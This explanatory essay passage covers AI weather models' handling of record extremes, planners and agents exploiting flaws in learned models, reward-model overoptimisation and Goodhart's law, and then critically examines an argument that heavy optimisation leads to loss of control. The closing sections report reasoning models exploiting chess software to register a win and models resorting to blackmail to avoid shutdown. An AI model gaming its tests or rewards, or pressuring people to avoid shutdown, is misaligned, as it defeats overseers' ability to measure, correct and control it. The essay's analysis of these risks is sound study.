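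The reduced training set still contained pressures this low, but only in storms outside the tropics. Those storms didn't help, probably because they draw on temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones run on the heat that condensing water releases. Strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. When Sun and colleagues removed only the Western Pacific's strong cyclones from the training data, the model still forecast intensification there, and on 3 of 13 storms it did about as well as the fully trained version. Yet even the fully trained version failed to reproduce the balance between wind and pressure near the centre of real cyclones, so its success with strong storms seems to have come more from similar examples than from the physics.

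In 2024, two AI models forecast extreme rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the highest value for that region in their training data. Here too, the models may have learned from similar events in other parts of the world, an explanation that Messori and colleagues attribute to other researchers. If so, rainfall that sets a local record may still be well within the range of a global model's training data.

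### Do AI models underestimate records?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They tested the models on every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a place was hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017, including about 163,000 heat records in 2020 alone. The AI models mostly had smaller errors across all weather, but the physics-based forecast did better on records at nearly every forecast range. The AI models underestimated the records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their outputs had a soft cap like that of the second function above.

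Even a perfect forecaster could show part of this pattern. The three AI models minimise a squared or similar error, so they tend to predict an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the true distribution of a day's temperature is normal with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the forecast is 38°C. Among such days that turn out hotter than 40°C, the average temperature is 41.1°C, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low on average. Among those hotter than 42°C, it is 4.7 degrees too low. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and concludes that errors growing with the margin don't by themselves show an inability to extrapolate. The physics-based forecast simulates a single future, so its peaks aren't reduced by averaging.

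Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the problem and repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast itself broke the record. The physics-based model still did better. But Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking for temperature depended on which reconstruction of the weather was treated as the truth. Measured against ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records than the physics-based forecast. For the intensity of wind records, the physics-based forecast had smaller errors whichever reconstruction was used.

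Comparing *ensembles* avoids the difficulty with averages. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that together give probabilities, and newer AI models can produce one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The difference was smaller at weather stations, where 62–63% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 50–52% for the AI ensembles.

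However, these "records" were relative to 1979–2017, and Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the version of WeatherNext 2 used for the 2022 forecasts was trained on data up to 2021. Its training data may therefore have included more extreme events at the same place for some of these records. When they moved the baseline to 1979–2021, four AI ensembles still forecast heat better than the physics-based ensemble. Two days ahead, their scores were 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations of local year-to-year variation beyond it.

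Much of that second figure comes from false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, perhaps partly because its climate differs slightly from that of ERA5, which defined the records. In the 28 cases where the heat occurred, three of the four AI ensembles had a higher loss than the physics-based one. For extreme cold, all four did better than the physics-based ensemble on the events that happened, and results for wind were mixed.

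Tropical cyclone forecasts show a similar split. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the cyclone's position than the physics-based ensemble did. It still underestimated peak winds. Sun and colleagues point out that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that aren't rare.

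The ensemble results address much of the criticism about heat and cold, but tests on local records can't show how a model would perform on an event unlike anything in its global data. Testing that requires removing events and retraining. Sun and colleagues did this with one older model, and a newer test on a different kind of model had better results. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a rainfall generator trained without the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. The generator produced storms throughout the excluded range when given only a withheld storm's first rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. However, the excluded range was defined by combinations of duration and intensity, so the generator may have learned from storms that were as long or as intense, but not both.

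### Searching a model for the best plan

Unlike a weather forecaster, a planner chooses among outcomes, so it can end up favouring plans that its model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that all have the same true value, and its model estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear about 2.5 better than it is, on average, because it is the one with the largest error. With a million plans, the figure is about 4.9. Training loss is optimistic for the same reason, since the parameters are chosen to make it low.

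This does not make the choice worse, since every plan was equally good. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans appears about 3.5 better than average and is actually about 1.8 better. Searching therefore still helps a lot, even though the chosen plan falls short of its estimate.

Search does harm when the model's errors are largest for the worst options. Suppose 90 familiar plans have a true value of 0 and a typical error of 0.1, while ten unfamiliar plans have a true value of −1 and a typical error of 3, because the model has no data on similar plans. The highest estimate among the unfamiliar plans will typically be about 3.6. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate will choose an unfamiliar one about 98% of the time and get −1, whereas choosing at random would give −0.1 on average. Optimisation therefore turns a failure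 to extrapolate, which might otherwise rarely matter, into the usual result.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The agent exploited a flaw in the simulator by moving in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. It survived for an average of about 2,090 steps in the simulator but only 193 in the real game, no better than random moves. Making the simulator more random removed this exploit. At the best setting, the agent survived an average of 918 steps in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the simulator became too hard to learn from, and the agent's score in the real game fell.

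The same thing happens with *reward models*, which developers train on people's comparisons of answers and then use to score a language model's output during further training. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large "gold" reward model stand in for people, trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, and optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. When they optimised by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score followed

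$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more optimisation before the decline.

A common remedy is to penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, but in these experiments the penalty worked much like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from that point. An ensemble of reward models can also help, but only with errors that its members don't share. A simpler precaution, similar to using a test set, is to evaluate the chosen plan with a second estimate made from separate data, although this doesn't improve the choice.

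### Is overfitting a case of Goodhart's law?

Economists and social scientists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control.

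Overfitting can be counted as a case of the law, with the training loss as the measure and the population loss as the goal. At first both fall, because most changes that lower one also lower the other. Eventually training runs out of such changes, and the training loss keeps falling while the population loss doesn't. Overfitting often also fits a stronger version of the law, in which further optimisation makes the goal *worse*. In the three-word example, the population loss rose without limit as the training loss approached its minimum. The optimism of selection can't explain this by itself, since picking the best-looking of 100 equally good plans does no worse than picking any other. Something must also make the better-scoring options worse, such as the extreme weights that a network needs when it has barely enough parameters to fit its data.

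If the comparison between networks and institutions is right, remedies for overfitting might carry over too. Early stopping, added noise and penalties on extreme solutions have plausible counterparts in institutions. For example, a school system could hold tests at unannounced times to make cramming less useful. Double descent suggests a much riskier remedy: adding capacity until the conflict between measure and goal eases. That can work for a network, but it would be reckless for an institution with the wrong aim.

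The main objection to treating overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law is that the law also covers two problems that overfitting doesn't involve. The first is that people react to being measured. When a university selects by exam score, applicants study the exam, and some cheat, whereas photographs in a training set don't react to being fitted. The second is that raising a measure achieves nothing if the measure is an effect of the goal rather than a cause of it. More examples from the same source cure overfitting, but they would solve neither problem. Overfitting still seems to be a case of Goodhart's law, but an unusually mild one, because the goal stays fixed and engineers can usually estimate it from held-out data, advantages that are missing in schools or banks.

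### When more optimisation does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask when optimising a measure becomes useless and when it becomes harmful. They write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy, which in most of their cases is independent of $G$. They then test whether $M$ and $G$ stay correlated among the options with the highest $M$ as that group shrinks. The answer depends on the *tails* of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly very large discrepancies become improbable.

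For example, suppose half of all options are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. We measure each with some error and find one with a high measured score, $M$. A good option needs an error of $M-1$ to get that score and a bad one needs an error of $M$, so the probability that the option is good depends on how much rarer an error of $M$ is than an error of $M-1$. The table gives this probability.

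| Distribution of errors | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, density proportional to $1/x^4$ from 1 upwards | 84% | 60% | 51% |

When errors are normally distributed, a higher score is always stronger evidence that an option is good. With exponential errors, raising the score eventually adds no further evidence. If the errors follow a power law, an enormous score almost certainly comes from an enormous error, which good and bad options are about equally likely to have, so raising the score from 3 to 100 loses nearly all the benefit of selection.

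El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the corresponding results for continuous goals. When both goal and discrepancy are normal, the correlation among the top options fades extremely slowly, and the goal keeps improving. When the goal is bounded, it reaches a plateau if the discrepancy is exponential, which they call weak Goodhart, and rises and then falls if the discrepancy follows a power law, which they call strong Goodhart. If both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail, and when the goal's tail is thicker, the measure gets better as selection gets stricter. They also construct a case in which the goal falls without limit and the discrepancy has its thickest tail on the worst options, much like the unfamiliar plans above.

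When the discrepancy between measure and goal is thick-tailed, their analysis suggests a rough stopping rule. If the two have an overall correlation of 0.99, it may be unsafe to select more narrowly than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. Averaging several measures gives limited help because the average has a tail as thick as the thickest among them, so they recommend robust statistical methods instead.

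El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, yet the setting that scored highest on the measure had a true value of only 986, when 56,539 was achievable. Because they set the faulty user model by hand, the simulation shows that optimising a fairly well correlated measure can give a very bad result, but not how often it does.

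They regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law but say it isn't yet clear how to predict it from their analysis. One obstacle is that the relevant tails are those of a distribution over all the networks that training might reach on one dataset, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives thin tails for a single fixed network across many possible datasets.

### From Goodhart's law to loss of control

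Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, extend this reasoning to general-purpose AI. They argue that training always falls short of the best possible value of its objective because of approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. The objective is also a proxy for what the developers want, since nobody can write human preferences down in full. Together these problems leave a discrepancy between the system's aim and the developers' goal, which can grow in every direction the objective fails to constrain. They think the discrepancy's tail is therefore unlikely to be thinner than the goal's, which makes strong Goodhart a "plausible default" under heavy optimisation. They then use *instrumental convergence*, the idea that staying in operation and gaining resources are useful for almost any aim, to argue that an autonomous system with the wrong aim would have reason to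 resist correction. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

The first step is correct but shows little. Maier and colleagues state that all three errors are nonnegative, but optimisation error can be negative. In the three-word example, stopping early lowered the population loss. Their conclusion still holds, because a trained network will almost never be exactly optimal. But a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time isn't optimal either, and falling short of an optimum is no evidence that further training does harm.

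The step about tails is the weakest. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. They also say that nobody can measure the tails for a real system, and not knowing whether a tail is thick is no reason to think that it is. The theorems also cover the case where the goal has the thicker tail and optimisation keeps helping, which later work by Majka and El-Mhamdi calls *benign* Goodhart. They assume ever-stricter selection from a fixed set of options by a fixed measure, but developers stop training at some point and often change the measure when they notice a model exploiting it.

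Even if strong Goodhart holds, it implies only that performance on the intended goal gets worse. The theorem would apply equally to a system that became useless and one that seized power. The argument for loss of control in particular depends on instrumental convergence, which Maier and colleagues assume, though they cite philosophers who dispute it. Controlled experiments are better evidence on this point than the theorems because they show the behaviour itself. Maier and colleagues cite tests in which reasoning models, told to beat a strong chess program, exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win, and others in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

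The claim that holds up best is that nobody can find the turning point in advance. Held-out data can reveal overfitting, but there is no held-out set for what people really want. There are only further measures, such as ratings, which a capable model may also learn to exploit. This is a good reason to be cautious about optimising hard against any single measure. It also makes the proposed limit hard to set, because a developer who doesn't know where the turning point is could set the limit beyond it, or so far short of it that much of the benefit is lost.
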